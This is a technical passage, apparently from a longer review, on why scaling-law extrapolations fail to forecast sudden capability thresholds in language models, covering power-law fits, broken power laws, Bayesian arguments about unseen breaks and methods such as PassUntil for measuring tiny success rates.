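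Variation between runs also limits how large the steps can be. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model with five seeds and measured a standard deviation in loss of about 0.0027. If half of all runs acquired a capability, that alone would cause a standard deviation of δ_k/2. So at that scale, no such capability could change the loss by much more than 0.005, although five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

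A benchmark average varies much more between runs if chance determines whether a run gains several abilities together than if it gains each one independently. In the earlier example of 20 tests, one shared skill raised 8 of the scores by 30 points each, and so raised the average by 12. If half of all runs acquire that skill, the average has a standard deviation of 6 points between runs. If each of the 8 tests instead needs its own skill, and runs acquire these independently with the same chance, the standard deviation is about 2 points.

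A forecast for one large run therefore needs both the probability that the model acquires the ability and the score it would get if it did. Multiplying them gives the expected score, which may follow a smooth curve that a forecaster can extrapolate. But a laboratory usually trains its largest model once, and that model will either have the ability or lack it.

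## Why a single power law fitted below a threshold fails above it

A forecast can fail badly even when there is no noise and no variation between training runs, as in the earlier numerical example, where the loss drops by 0.2 at 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a forecaster has runs at 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, with losses of 1.200, 1.091, 0.994 and 0.908, and wants to predict the loss at 10^25 FLOP.

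### Fitting the example

On logarithmic axes the four points lie almost on a straight line. The best-fitting pure power law is

L = 1.199 × (C/10^20)^(−0.040)

which misses each point by only about 0.1 percent. At 10^25 FLOP it predicts a loss of 0.753. The true value is 0.562, so the forecast is 34 percent too high. According to the fitted law, reaching 0.562 would take about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, some 1,400 times the compute it really takes.

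The forecaster might blame the formula and add a constant term. This recovers the law below the threshold exactly, L = (C/10^20)^(−0.05) + 0.2, with no error on any of the four points. Its prediction for 10^25 is slightly worse:

| Training compute (FLOP) | True loss | Pure power law | Exact law below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| 10^24 | 0.631 | 0.826 | 0.831 |
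| 10^25 | 0.562 | 0.753 | 0.762 |
| 10^26 | 0.501 | 0.686 | 0.701 |

The pure power law comes closer only because its two errors partly cancel. Leaving out the constant lowers its prediction by 0.009, which offsets a little of the 0.2 error from ignoring the threshold.

Error bars don't reveal the failure either. The standard 90 percent confidence band for the pure power law at 10^25 FLOP runs from 0.748 to 0.758, which excludes both the true loss and the 0.762 that the exact lower law predicts. Zhao and Ren show with simulated runs that these bands widen with distance from the data, and note that they are conditional on the power law and its floor. The band covers uncertainty about the formula's constants, but not the possibility that the formula stops applying.

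If the power law fitted below the threshold is exact, extending it past a jump overestimates the loss by δ_k, the amount that the missing capability had been adding. If the threshold produces a kink instead, the error starts at zero and grows towards δ_k. For three-digit addition, the error would be too small to notice in pretraining loss, but a forecast of a benchmark average in which addition counts for a fifth of the total could be wrong by up to 20 points.

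### Why earlier runs cannot locate the threshold

The 0.2 drop could come at 10^24 FLOP, at 10^27 FLOP, or never, if 0.2 is the permanent floor.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Threshold at 10^24 | Threshold at 10^27 | No threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.200 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 10^23 | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.908 |
| 10^25 | 0.562 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 10^28 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.598 |

The three curves are identical at every point below 10^24 FLOP. If the measurements are noisy, and the noise doesn't depend on where the threshold lies, then any set of losses from below 10^24 is equally probable in all three cases:

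P(losses | threshold at 10^24) = P(losses | threshold at 10^27) = P(losses | no threshold)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing data are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. The ratio here is 1, so the odds do not change. A forecaster who began by thinking thresholds of 10^24 and 10^27 equally likely should still think so after a thousand runs below 10^24. No statistical method can avoid this, because the results of those runs are equally probable under both hypotheses.

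The four losses lie so close to a smooth curve that they rule out a drop of 0.2 at any threshold between 10^20 and 10^23 FLOP, but they provide no evidence against a drop at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

This argument assumes that the forecaster uses only the total loss and that the capability has no effect on that loss below the threshold. The second assumption may well be false, because on some of the emergent tasks that Wei and colleagues collected, the probability of the correct answer was already rising while scores were near chance. In such cases, small models contain some information about the threshold, but a forecaster would probably have to measure performance on the task itself to find it, because the effect on total loss would be too small to see.

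### Fitting across the threshold

A forecaster with runs on both sides of the threshold can make the opposite mistake and overestimate how steeply loss falls with compute. A pure power law fitted to the losses at 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP has an exponent of 0.090. The true slope on logarithmic axes has a magnitude of about 0.04 below the threshold and 0.05 above it, so the fitted exponent is about twice as large as either.

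A least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes between neighbouring points. Here those slopes are 0.039, 0.158 and 0.050, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the fitted exponent is about 0.090, which is steeper than the curve on either side of the threshold. The middle slope comes mostly from the jump, spread over a factor of ten in compute. The result also depends on which runs the forecaster includes, and seven runs from 10^20 to 10^26 give an exponent of 0.068. If the curve had a kink instead of a jump, the fitted exponent would lie between the slopes on the two sides.

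At 10^28 FLOP, the line with exponent 0.090 predicts a loss of 0.296, but the true loss is 0.398. The forecast, which was too pessimistic before the threshold, is too optimistic after it because the line extrapolates a one-time drop in loss as if it were a permanent rate of progress.

This mistake is easy to detect. Although the line accounts for 94 percent of the variation in log loss, it misses individual points by 2 to 9 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the line fitted below the threshold.

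### Curvature without a threshold

A single power law can also fail when there is no threshold. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. They trained transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted the final losses with two formulas:

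- L = a + eC^(−f), a single power law with a floor
- L = a + bC^(−c) + eC^(−f), with a second power law added

The second formula, called a broken power law, is a smooth sum of two terms with no break at any particular amount of compute. For the widely used optimizer AdamW, the single law accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in loss and the two-term law for more than 99.99 percent. With the published constants, the single law gives a loss about 1 percent lower than the two-term law near both ends of the compute range and slightly higher in the middle. Extended to GPT-3's compute, the single law gives a loss of about 1.98 and the two-term law about 2.05.

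The exponent of the single law also depended heavily on the assumed floor. When Ferbach and colleagues capped the floor a at 0.11, the best exponent was 0.048. When they let it rise to about 1.05, the best exponent for the same runs was 0.074. They found a similar effect in the losses OpenAI plotted for GPT-4 and its smaller test models, where the exponent was 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one.

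These fits are weaker evidence for a second term than they appear, because the result depends on how one counts compute. When the team excluded embeddings from the count, the single law fitted just as well as the two-term law. Embeddings make up 48 percent of the parameters in their 186-million-parameter model but only 10 percent in their largest. Including them therefore shifts small models along the compute axis much more than large ones, which can bend a straight line.

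More runs would improve the estimate of the floor, but possibly not enough. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted several scaling laws to independent samples of runs with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near the data but diverged farther away because their estimates of the floor varied widely. The researchers consider such estimates unreliable until the curve begins to level off. To detect a coming threshold, a forecaster would have to separate the permanent part of the floor from the temporary part caused by capabilities not yet acquired, but small runs can barely determine the total.

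### Exponents that settle slowly

The two-term formula has no lasting exponent until one of its terms dominates. Above the floor, its slope on logarithmic axes is an average of c and f, weighted by the current size of each term:

local exponent = (c × bC^(−c) + f × eC^(−f)) / (bC^(−c) + eC^(−f))

If c is larger than f, the steep term shrinks faster and the local exponent drifts from c towards f. For the steep term's share to fall from 90 to 10 percent, the ratio of the two terms must fall by a factor of 81, so compute must grow by a factor of

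81^(1/(c − f))

Ferbach's fit for AdamW has c = 0.211 and f = 0.030, so this factor is more than 10^10. A researcher could fit a convincing straight line to any few orders of magnitude within that range and get a different exponent each time.

*4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found slow drift of this kind in a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically. It replaced the network with a linear model that has d adjustable parameters. The input has many components, and the size of component j is proportional to j^(−α). The correct output is a weighted sum of these components, with weights j^(−β). A random matrix mixes the components into the d features available to the model, and training uses each example only once.

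The loss after r training steps is then roughly a sum of up to four terms, each a power law in r, d or both. They represent:

- the part of the problem that the model has not yet had time to learn
- the part that is beyond the capacity of a model with d parameters
- features that the random mixing has distorted, which are slower to learn
- noise from training on a few random examples at a time

Different values of α and β make different terms important. Paquette and colleagues identify four main phases and three further subphases, and derive the exponent that the compute-optimal curve eventually reaches in each. Each phase is a type of problem defined by α and β, so a model doesn't move from one phase to another as compute grows, and the boundaries between phases are not compute thresholds.

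The exponents can take a very long time to reach their final values, especially for problems near a boundary between phases. With a day of computing on one A100 GPU, the researchers reached model sizes at which the measured exponents were still changing. They call this a potential warning for scaling laws derived from experiments. For some problems, they could not simulate models large enough to agree closely with the theory.

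The drift can be small. They estimate that about 1,000 parameters are enough to keep the error in the exponent within 0.05 in every phase. But over a thousandfold increase in compute, an error of 0.05 changes the predicted loss by a factor of 1.4. The model is linear and minimizes squared error, so it shows that long drifts can occur without thresholds, but not how long they last in language models.

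When a pure power law is fitted to smaller runs, smooth curvature tends to make its forecasts for larger runs too optimistic, while a new capability tends to make them too pessimistic. A sum of shrinking power laws, with or without a floor, always becomes flatter on logarithmic axes because the slower terms gradually dominate. If a large run lands well below the extrapolated line and the training recipe has not changed, this kind of curvature is therefore a poor explanation. The same reasoning does not apply to a law with a fitted floor, because overestimating the floor also makes the forecast too pessimistic.

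### Predicting task scores from loss

Forecasts of downstream tasks have a mixed record. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, had one of the clearest successes. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. First they fitted a law that predicts loss from compute and the number of tokens per parameter. Then they fitted a second law that predicts the share of wrong answers from loss:

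average error = u − v × e^(−wL)

where u, v and w are constants. Putting the predicted loss into the second formula gives a predicted error rate for a model that nobody has trained yet.

The largest model in the fit had 1.4 billion parameters. The model being forecast had 6.9 billion and took about 24 times as much compute. The forecast of its average error over 17 tasks was off by 0.05 percent of the true value on one collection of text, RedPajama, and by 0.14 and 2.9 percent on the other two.

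Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, they missed the error rate by 26 to 82 percent, depending on the training text. Removing the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the second fit also raised the error in forecasting the average on RedPajama from 0.05 to 10.64 percent, and the law for task scores then had to extend over a factor of about 280 in compute instead of 24.

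Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This is a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, but it also removes any task whose threshold lies above that size. They report that adding tasks such as MMLU, on which their models scored close to chance, does not invalidate the result. This is unsurprising, because a task on which every model stays at chance adds only a constant to the average. The fit would fail for a larger model that had learned to do the task.

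### How common irregular scaling is

The 18 tasks that Lourie and colleagues found predictable in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* make up 39 percent of the full set of 46. On these, scores lay close to a straight line after a suitable transformation of the loss. The team sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- inverse, where scores get worse as the loss improves
- nonmonotonic, where scores change direction
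- noisy, where scores improve but scatter widely
- trendless, where scores have no clear relation to loss
- breakthrough, where scores follow an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate

Only the breakthrough group has the shape that the piecewise model predicts, so the 61 percent figure does not measure the share of tasks with thresholds. A task may be in the noisy group only because it has too few questions or because its scores vary by chance between runs. But the breakthrough group may also be missing some tasks whose thresholds lie beyond the largest model, since a task on which every model is still guessing can look trendless.

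The trend for a task can also change with the experimental set-up. Ten of the tasks appeared in another project, by Magnusson and colleagues, which used different model designs, prompts and answer formats. Lourie's team compared the two projects using 200 saved versions of Magnusson's models, which had 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Three tasks stood out:

- On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean scaling law in Magnusson's. The two projects gave the models different numbers of answer choices.
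- On MMLU, scores improved in both projects, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise differed greatly.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's models had no visible trend. Gadre's models covered a wider range of losses, and the trend was clearer.

The BoolQ result is a reason to be cautious about the 39 percent figure, since a task can change category just because a researcher trains a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that the two projects may share unnoticed biases. They present their result as a description of current practice and think better measurement and fitting could make more tasks predictable.

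### Better forecasts above chance

Some later forecasts of single tasks have been considerably more accurate. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0, and A and α are constants for each test. The curve is S-shaped, so it can describe a score that stays near zero and then climbs without needing a threshold to explain the change.

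Krajewski and colleagues fitted this law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across 12 tests, including school science, mathematics and programming, the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K's word problems. In a separate comparison, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-stage method were off by 4.4 and 4.7 points. They attribute the difference to errors in the first stage, which the second stage amplifies.

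The direct law also has limits near chance. The team fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, and found that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. Whether scores rose above chance also depended on the training text. The main models learned from a mixture of web pages, program code and mathematics. When the team trained models on web text alone, with budgets up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, so the law could not be fitted to them.

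Other researchers keep the two-stage approach but replace the average loss with more informative measures. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses task-specific measures that improve smoothly even when pretraining loss is no longer very informative about the task. It tests them by using checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps, which takes about 18 times as much compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that a single S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy is too rigid, and instead trains a neural network to predict future accuracy from past accuracy and the losses on individual tokens. This could capture more of the irregular shapes that Lourie's team found, if the network was trained on similar ones.

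These results fit the piecewise model reasonably well. A single law can predict accurately within one segment, and both Gadre's and Krajewski's teams selected tasks or runs that were already above chance. Total loss has been predictable over a much wider range of compute. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Any capabilities that GPT-4 gained over that range changed total loss too little to spoil the forecast, so the forecast could not have revealed them.

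## Broken power laws and the limit on predicting past an unseen break

When a single power law can't fit a curve, one remedy is a formula whose slope can change. The best-known is the broken neural scaling law, which Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2022 and tested on curves from language, vision, robotics, game playing and many other areas. It often extrapolates well once the data extend past a break. But making the formula more flexible does not let it predict a sharp break that lies beyond the data.

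### The formula

y = a + b × x^(−c_0) × Π (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i × f_i)

Here y is a performance measure such as loss or error rate, x is a resource such as compute or data, and Π is the product over all n breaks. The constants are:

- a, the value that y approaches as x grows without limit
- b, which sets the height of the curve
- c_0, the steepness of the first segment on logarithmic axes
- d_i, the position of break i
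- c_i, the change in steepness at that break (positive if the curve becomes steeper)
- f_i, which sets how gradual the change is

With no breaks, this is the ordinary power law with a floor. If the curve starts with a flat stretch at chance level, c_0 is 0 and b is the gap between chance and the floor.

Subtracting a and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(y − a) = ln b − c_0 ln x − Σ c_i × f_i × ln(1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))

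The term for that break is nearly zero far below d_i and nearly c_i × ln(x/d_i) far above it, where it makes the line steeper by c_i. The slope goes from 10 to 90 percent of its total change while x grows by a factor of 81^f_i, which is 81 if f_i is 1 and 1.6 if f_i is 0.1. As f_i approaches 0, the term becomes exactly zero below d_i and exactly c_i × ln(x/d_i) above it, so two straight lines meet in a kink at d_i.

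A jump requires two breaks close together, one that makes the curve much steeper and one that undoes the change. In the running example, the loss falls from 0.831 to 0.631 at 10^24 FLOP, so its logarithm falls by 0.275. Fitting this fall into a 1 percent increase in compute, with a = 0, requires c_1 ≈ 28 and c_2 ≈ −28. The closer the two breaks are, the larger these constants become in magnitude. A curve that drops straight to its final floor needs only one break with a very large c_i, because the floor stops the fall.

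Bryant and Liu count three constants in a broken power law, plus three more for each break, so a jump, which has two breaks, takes nine. Seven runs between 10^20 and 10^26 FLOP could not determine all nine. If the runs are a factor of ten apart, the steep part of the jump could also lie anywhere between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP.

A fitted break also does not imply a threshold. Ferbach and colleagues fitted a sum of two power laws to their AdamW runs, and that sum can be rewritten exactly as a broken power law with one break. Its f_1 is about 5.5, which makes the break extremely gradual. Caballero's team calls any curve with at least one break "emergent", which would include this one, so their definition is much broader than the usual one.

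### Extrapolation tests

The main tests used a public benchmark of 72 vision curves and 20 language curves, which plot performance against the amount of training data. The vision curves show how often pretrained networks misclassify images after seeing a few examples of each class. The language curves cover translation, next-token prediction and BIG-Bench tasks. Caballero and colleagues fitted each formula to results from the smaller training sets and compared its predictions with results from the larger ones.

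The broken power law gave the best predictions on 69 percent of the vision tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks. The four alternatives were a pure power law, a power law with a constant, and two formulas that can also describe a slow start. The best alternative on vision, an S-shaped law that starts at chance level, gave the best predictions on 14 percent of the tasks. No alternative did so on more than 10 percent of the language tasks.

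The broken law sometimes predicted much less accurately than its rivals. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, its predictions for one network that saw 25 examples of each class were typically off by about 19 percent, while a pure power law's were off by about 8 percent. On a unit-conversion task with one worked example in the prompt, the broken law's error was seven times that of the best rival. It was also less accurate than a pure power law on both versions of a question-answering task based on Wikidata.

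Counting wins does not show how large such losses are. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports average errors on the same benchmark and several other collections. An error of 0.04 means predictions are typically off by about 4 percent.

| Curves | Pure power law | S-shaped law | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 for image classification | 0.105 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
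| 44 for language | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| 192 from large language models | 0.073 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| 16 with double descent | 0.114 | 0.091 | 0.047 |

On the image curves, the broken law is barely better on average than the S-shaped law, despite doing best on five times as many tasks. On the 192 curves from large language models, it is the worst of the three laws. It has a clear advantage on double descent, where the error falls, rises and then falls again, because neither of the others can change direction.

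Caballero's team concedes that a formula with enough segments can fit any smooth curve. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an extension that takes several inputs at once, such as model size and training steps. A close fit is therefore no evidence that the formula is right, and only predictions for new data can test it.

The 2026 paper also suggests that predictive accuracy depends on more than flexibility. The unified law predicted best on 14 of 23 vision tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Most of the laws it was compared with were simplified versions of the same formula, and these versions can approximate the same curves if they have enough breaks. Its advantage over them must therefore come from how it combines the inputs.

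Another safeguard is to penalize extra constants, as *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) does with a score called AICc. For scaling with the amount of data, a smoothly broken power law consistently scored better than power laws with and without a floor. But AICc measures the fit to existing data, so it can support a break that has already happened but can't predict the next one. The usual way to choose the number of breaks is to set aside the few largest runs and keep the number that predicts them best, and it has the same limitation.

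A recent test from robotics has compute on the horizontal axis. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models to predict how a scene will change when a robot moves. They fitted four formulas to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then predicted the errors of models with 4 billion and 8 billion:

| Formula | Prediction error, real robot (thousandths) | Prediction error, simulation (thousandths) |
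|---|---|---|
| Power law with floor | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Broken power law, one break | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified law, one break | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Second-order power law | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The second-order law has an exponent that changes steadily with the logarithm of compute. It has four constants, while the broken law has six. On these curves, a steady change of slope corrected the plain power law better than a break at a particular point did.

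### Four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues looked for the limit of their method using a task with a very sharp break. They trained a small one-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples. Each point on their curve is the average of more than 1,000 runs with different random seeds. At about 415 examples, the curve changes from one power law to a much steeper one.

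The formula accurately predicted the results for larger training sets only when it was fitted to data that included runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the position of the break. Noise was part of the reason, since even an average of 1,000 runs is not exact. To remove this noise, the team generated artificial points from the fitted formula. Even with perfect measurements and the right type of formula, accurate extrapolation required points up to at least 415 examples.

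In principle, perfect measurements from any stretch of such a curve would determine all its constants. In practice, a sharp break leaves almost no trace on the curve before it. The table shows how far y − a falls below the first segment's straight line if c_i is 1:

| f_i | At one tenth of the break position | At half the break position | At the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.014% | 2.8% | 19% |
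| 0.1 | 0.000000001% | 0.01% | 7% |

If f_i is 1, a forecaster could detect the break when only a tenth of the way to it. If f_i is 0.1, the break shifts the curve by only 0.01 percent at the halfway point, much less than the usual difference between runs with different seeds. A perfectly sharp break does not affect the curve before it occurs.

Caballero and colleagues draw two limits from this:

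- If a curve has a sufficiently sharp break, the data must reach a certain minimum scale before perfect extrapolation is possible, even with unlimited runs.
- If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest run, no current method can extrapolate past it.

They also found that runs from before a sharp break are often useless for predicting performance long after it, so discarding them can help. The exception is when only one run lies beyond the break, because one point cannot determine a slope.

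This experiment measured scale in training examples, not compute, and kept the network's size fixed. The factor of 1.7 therefore can't be read as how far past a compute threshold a laboratory would have to train. If model size had grown in proportion to the data, as it roughly does on the compute-optimal curve, 1.7 times the data would mean about three times the compute. The network also learned only addition, so its total loss shows the break far more clearly than a general language model's would.

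*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* reaches the same conclusion with a parity task that depends on four bits out of 40. The loss shows no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, but the unified law still extrapolated the results accurately. A noiseless simulation again showed that the fitted points must lie close enough to each break. Having several inputs may make it easier to get close to a break, because a forecaster can, for example, train a large network for a short time.

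If no new sharp break occurs, a fitted curve can forecast accurately far beyond its data. Caballero's team reports one accurate forecast of a task score at more than 100,000 times the scale of the largest run in the fit. But a forecaster can't tell from the data whether a new sharp break lies ahead.

### Ranges instead of a single curve

Some newer methods predict a range of outcomes instead of a single curve. Lee and colleagues use a prior-data fitted network, a transformer trained to forecast from artificial examples. A program generates a random scaling curve, adds noise and hides the points after a cut-off, and the network learns to assign high probability to the hidden points. After training on 1.6 million such curves, the network can take the first part of a real curve and immediately give a probability distribution for the rest.

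The artificial curves include smooth ones, ones with one to three breaks, and ones that fall, rise and fall again, so nobody has to choose the number of breaks for each new curve. The average error was 0.028 on the image curves, compared with 0.041 for the broken power law, and 0.027 on the curves from large language models, compared with 0.100. The stated probabilities also matched the observed frequencies better than those of the other Bayesian methods on three of the four collections. The exception was the image curves, where a Bayesian version of the S-shaped law did better.

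But the network cannot predict a new downward break, because Lee and colleagues deliberately left that problem out of its training. For artificial curves that only fall, they always placed the cut-off after the last break. They reason that without any information about a future break "almost anything could happen", so training on such cases would make the ranges too wide and the predictions worse. The network does learn that a rising curve will eventually turn down. In the one example they describe as a failure, the data ended while the curve was still falling, and the network did not predict the rise that followed.

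*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* instead trains a network, NeuNeu, on data from 144 real training runs of language models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the first 20 percent of a new run, NeuNeu predicts the model's accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped law that predicts accuracy from loss. When two runs had different set-ups, NeuNeu correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score 77 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the S-shaped law.

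NeuNeu also did well on model families outside its training data, including models of up to 12 billion parameters. The S-shaped and broken laws had about four times as much error on these families as on new seeds of familiar models, even though they received the true future loss. However, they applied a relationship learned from other models, while NeuNeu received the new model's early scores. About 90 percent of NeuNeu's improvement over the S-shaped law came from using a neural network that takes those scores as input, and the rest came from the losses on individual tokens.

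NeuNeu could learn to recognize signs of a coming break if its training runs contained enough breaks preceded by similar signs, but the published tests do not measure this separately. NeuNeu is also given the first 20 percent of each run, so it forecasts over at most a fivefold increase in compute within that same run. Its range from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained 77.6 percent of the true scores, close to the intended 80 percent, but this is an average over many tasks and runs. If 2 percent of scores came after an unexpected break, the ranges could miss all of them and still look well calibrated.

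Prediction ranges can also contain the real score more often because the test is easier. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives 95 percent prediction ranges for scores on public leaderboards, and nearly all of them contained the real score. When predicting a model's score, the method leaves out related models of the same size, but unrelated models of that size can stay in the data. This tests forecasts for a new model more than forecasts for a scale nobody has reached.

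### A forecast with an unknown threshold

A forecaster can add the missing possibility explicitly. Take the running example with data up to 10^23 FLOP, and suppose the forecaster knows that 0.2 of the loss comes from one missing capability, but not where its threshold lies. Suppose also that the threshold is equally likely to turn up at any point on the logarithmic compute axis, at a rate of 0.2 expected thresholds per tenfold increase in compute. (The rate and the drop in loss are both 0.2 only by coincidence.)

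Between 10^23 and 10^25 there are two tenfold increases, so the expected number is 0.4. The chance that the threshold comes in this interval is

1 − e^(−0.4) = 0.33

The loss at 10^25 will be 0.562 if it does and 0.762 if it doesn't, so the mean forecast is

0.67 × 0.762 + 0.33 × 0.562 = 0.696

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chance of a break by then | Loss without a break | Loss with a break | Mean forecast |
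|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 18% | 0.831 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 10^25 | 33% | 0.762 | 0.562 | 0.696 |
| 10^26 | 45% | 0.701 | 0.501 | 0.611 |
| 10^28 | 63% | 0.598 | 0.398 | 0.472 |

No model will have a loss near the mean forecast of 0.696 at 10^25. The mean will be off by 0.066 if there is no break and by 0.134 if there is one. It is the right forecast only if the goal is to minimize average squared error over many such forecasts.

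The two possible outcomes are more useful for making decisions than their mean. Suppose the missing capability is dangerous and a precaution is worth taking only if the capability appears. The mean loss of 0.696 is above the 0.562 that indicates the capability, so someone who looked only at the mean might skip the precaution. But with a 33 percent chance that the capability appears, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the harm it would prevent is more than about three times its cost.

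A percentile range can also mislead. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, 0.562 to 0.762, includes both outcomes but suggests that values between them are plausible. If the chance of a break were 4 percent, the same kind of range would exclude the break. Stating both outcomes with their probabilities avoids both problems.

This also explains why Lee's team could improve its accuracy by ignoring future breaks. In the example, always predicting 0.762 is exactly right two times out of three. This strategy would score well on most tests of forecasting methods, because they average over many curves, few of which break just after the cut-off.

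The assumed rate affects the probability of each of the two outcomes but not the outcomes themselves. At 0.05 thresholds per tenfold increase, the chance of a break by 10^25 is 10 percent and the mean forecast is 0.743. At 0.5 thresholds, the chance is 63 percent and the mean is 0.636.

The forecaster's own runs only weakly constrain the rate. They cover three tenfold increases without a threshold, which has a probability of e^(−3r) if the rate is r. That probability is 5 percent at a rate of 1, so the runs rule out only rates above about 1 with 95 percent confidence. If every rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives a 40 percent chance of a break by 10^25. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to low rates, yields 23 percent. Smooth data can therefore lower the estimated rate of thresholds, but they don't help locate the next one.

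A better source for this rate would be a large set of tasks chosen before researchers saw the results. If they followed 20 tasks, each over five tenfold increases in compute, and saw 20 sudden improvements, the rate would be 20/100, or 0.2 per task per tenfold increase. Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities can't provide this rate because it leaves out the tasks that improved smoothly.

The robot models allow a rough calculation with real data. Zholus and colleagues tested four skills in simulation and found that each began to appear at a different amount of compute:

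- reaching a position, at about 10^20 FLOP
- moving while holding an object, at about 3 × 10^20
- getting around an obstacle, at about 10^21
- pushing an object towards a target, at about 10^22

The researchers' runs covered about 3.7 tenfold increases in compute, so four skills in four tasks is a rate of 0.27 per task per tenfold increase. This is probably too high as a general estimate, because the researchers designed the tasks to range from easy to hard and all four skills happened to appear within the range they tested. Most of these improvements were also gradual.

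A rate of breaks for individual tasks doesn't apply to total loss either, because most skills change the total too little to notice. To predict a benchmark average, a forecaster would need to know how often thresholds occur, how much weight each task has and how many tasks share a threshold. A constant rate is a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known, but experiments that measure the capability itself in smaller models could give a better estimate.

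## Locating a threshold with smaller models

A curve fitted to total loss cannot show where a sharp break lies beyond the data, so a forecaster trying to locate a particular threshold has to study the ability itself. Ordinary test scores barely distinguish models below the threshold, so researchers have tried four ways to get more information from these models: measuring tiny success rates, finetuning on the task, separating easy questions from hard ones, and looking for an earlier change inside the network.

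### Sampling until an answer passes

A test of 100 questions can't distinguish a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts from one that never succeeds. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures such low rates with a procedure called PassUntil. The model answers the same question repeatedly, with tokens sampled according to their probabilities, until r answers have passed. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The team set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after about 100,000 attempts. In a pilot test on two BIG-Bench tasks, small public models solved most questions at least once in 10,000 attempts.

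To turn these rates into a forecast, Hu and colleagues assume that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls towards zero as a power law in model size N. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the success rate

P = e^(−cN^(−α)), or ln(−ln P) = ln c − α ln N

The second version is a straight line, which a forecaster can extend. Krajewski and colleagues later used the same form with compute in place of model size, but only for models that already scored above chance.

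This curve has no exact threshold, so the forecaster has to choose a score that counts as having the ability and solve for N. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one with 1 billion succeeds once in 1,000. An ordinary test would probably score both at zero. The formula gives α = 0.22 and predicts a 10 percent success rate at about 140 billion parameters. If the larger model's true rate were 2 in 1,000, the prediction would fall to 41 billion. With data growing in proportion to model size, the two predictions differ twelvefold in compute, so small errors in the measured rates can change the forecast substantially.

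Such errors are likely when r is 1. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of about 7 in 1,000, because a few early successes raise the average. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) with r of at least 2 removes this bias. Part of the bias also cancels if the evaluator measures the large model the same way as the small ones.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on program code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted the models up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of the largest:

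| Test | Measured | Forecast, one curve per test | Forecast, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), code series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
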